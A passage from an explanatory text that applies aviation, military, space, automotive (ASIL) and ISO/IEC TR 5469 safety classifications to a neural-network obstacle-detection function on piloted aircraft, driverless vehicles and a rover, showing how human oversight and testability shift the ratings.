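On an aircraft with a pilot in charge, engineers might justify level C, which Dmitriev and colleagues assigned to a sign reader that can brake. The function would then be within both ED-324's and EASA's limits. The FAA could consider it through an issue paper, but approving it would be a larger step than approving an adviser at level D. Without a pilot, a missed person or vehicle could cause deaths, which would put the function at level B or A and outside both European limits.

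On a military truck with nobody on board, the severity is catastrophic and the control is autonomous, so the index is 1. The index stays at 1 with one independent safeguard, such as a bumper that cuts the power, and rises to 2 with several. If the network only marks obstacles on a screen for a driver who is already watching the road, the index is 3.

For the rover, hitting a rock could end the mission, which suggests category B. The handbook covers this case, and the safety cage might be a program that stops the rover when it tilts too far. For a driverless car, the injuries could be fatal, pedestrians are common, and nobody inside can take over, so the result is ASIL D. An attentive driver who could usually brake in time would lower that to ASIL C or B.

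Under TR 5469, the usage level is A1, the strictest, because the network makes the decision itself in a working safety system. Engineers could disagree about the network's class, choosing class II if they think testing and monitoring can give enough confidence in an image network, and class III if they doubt it.

Suppose engineers replaced the camera with three distance sensors, and the image network with a small one they could test on a complete grid. The vehicle could still hit the same people and rocks, and nobody would gain a new way to intervene, so the function would keep its aviation level, military index, space category and ASIL. Only its class under TR 5469 would improve, because engineers would have methods that can show what the network will do.
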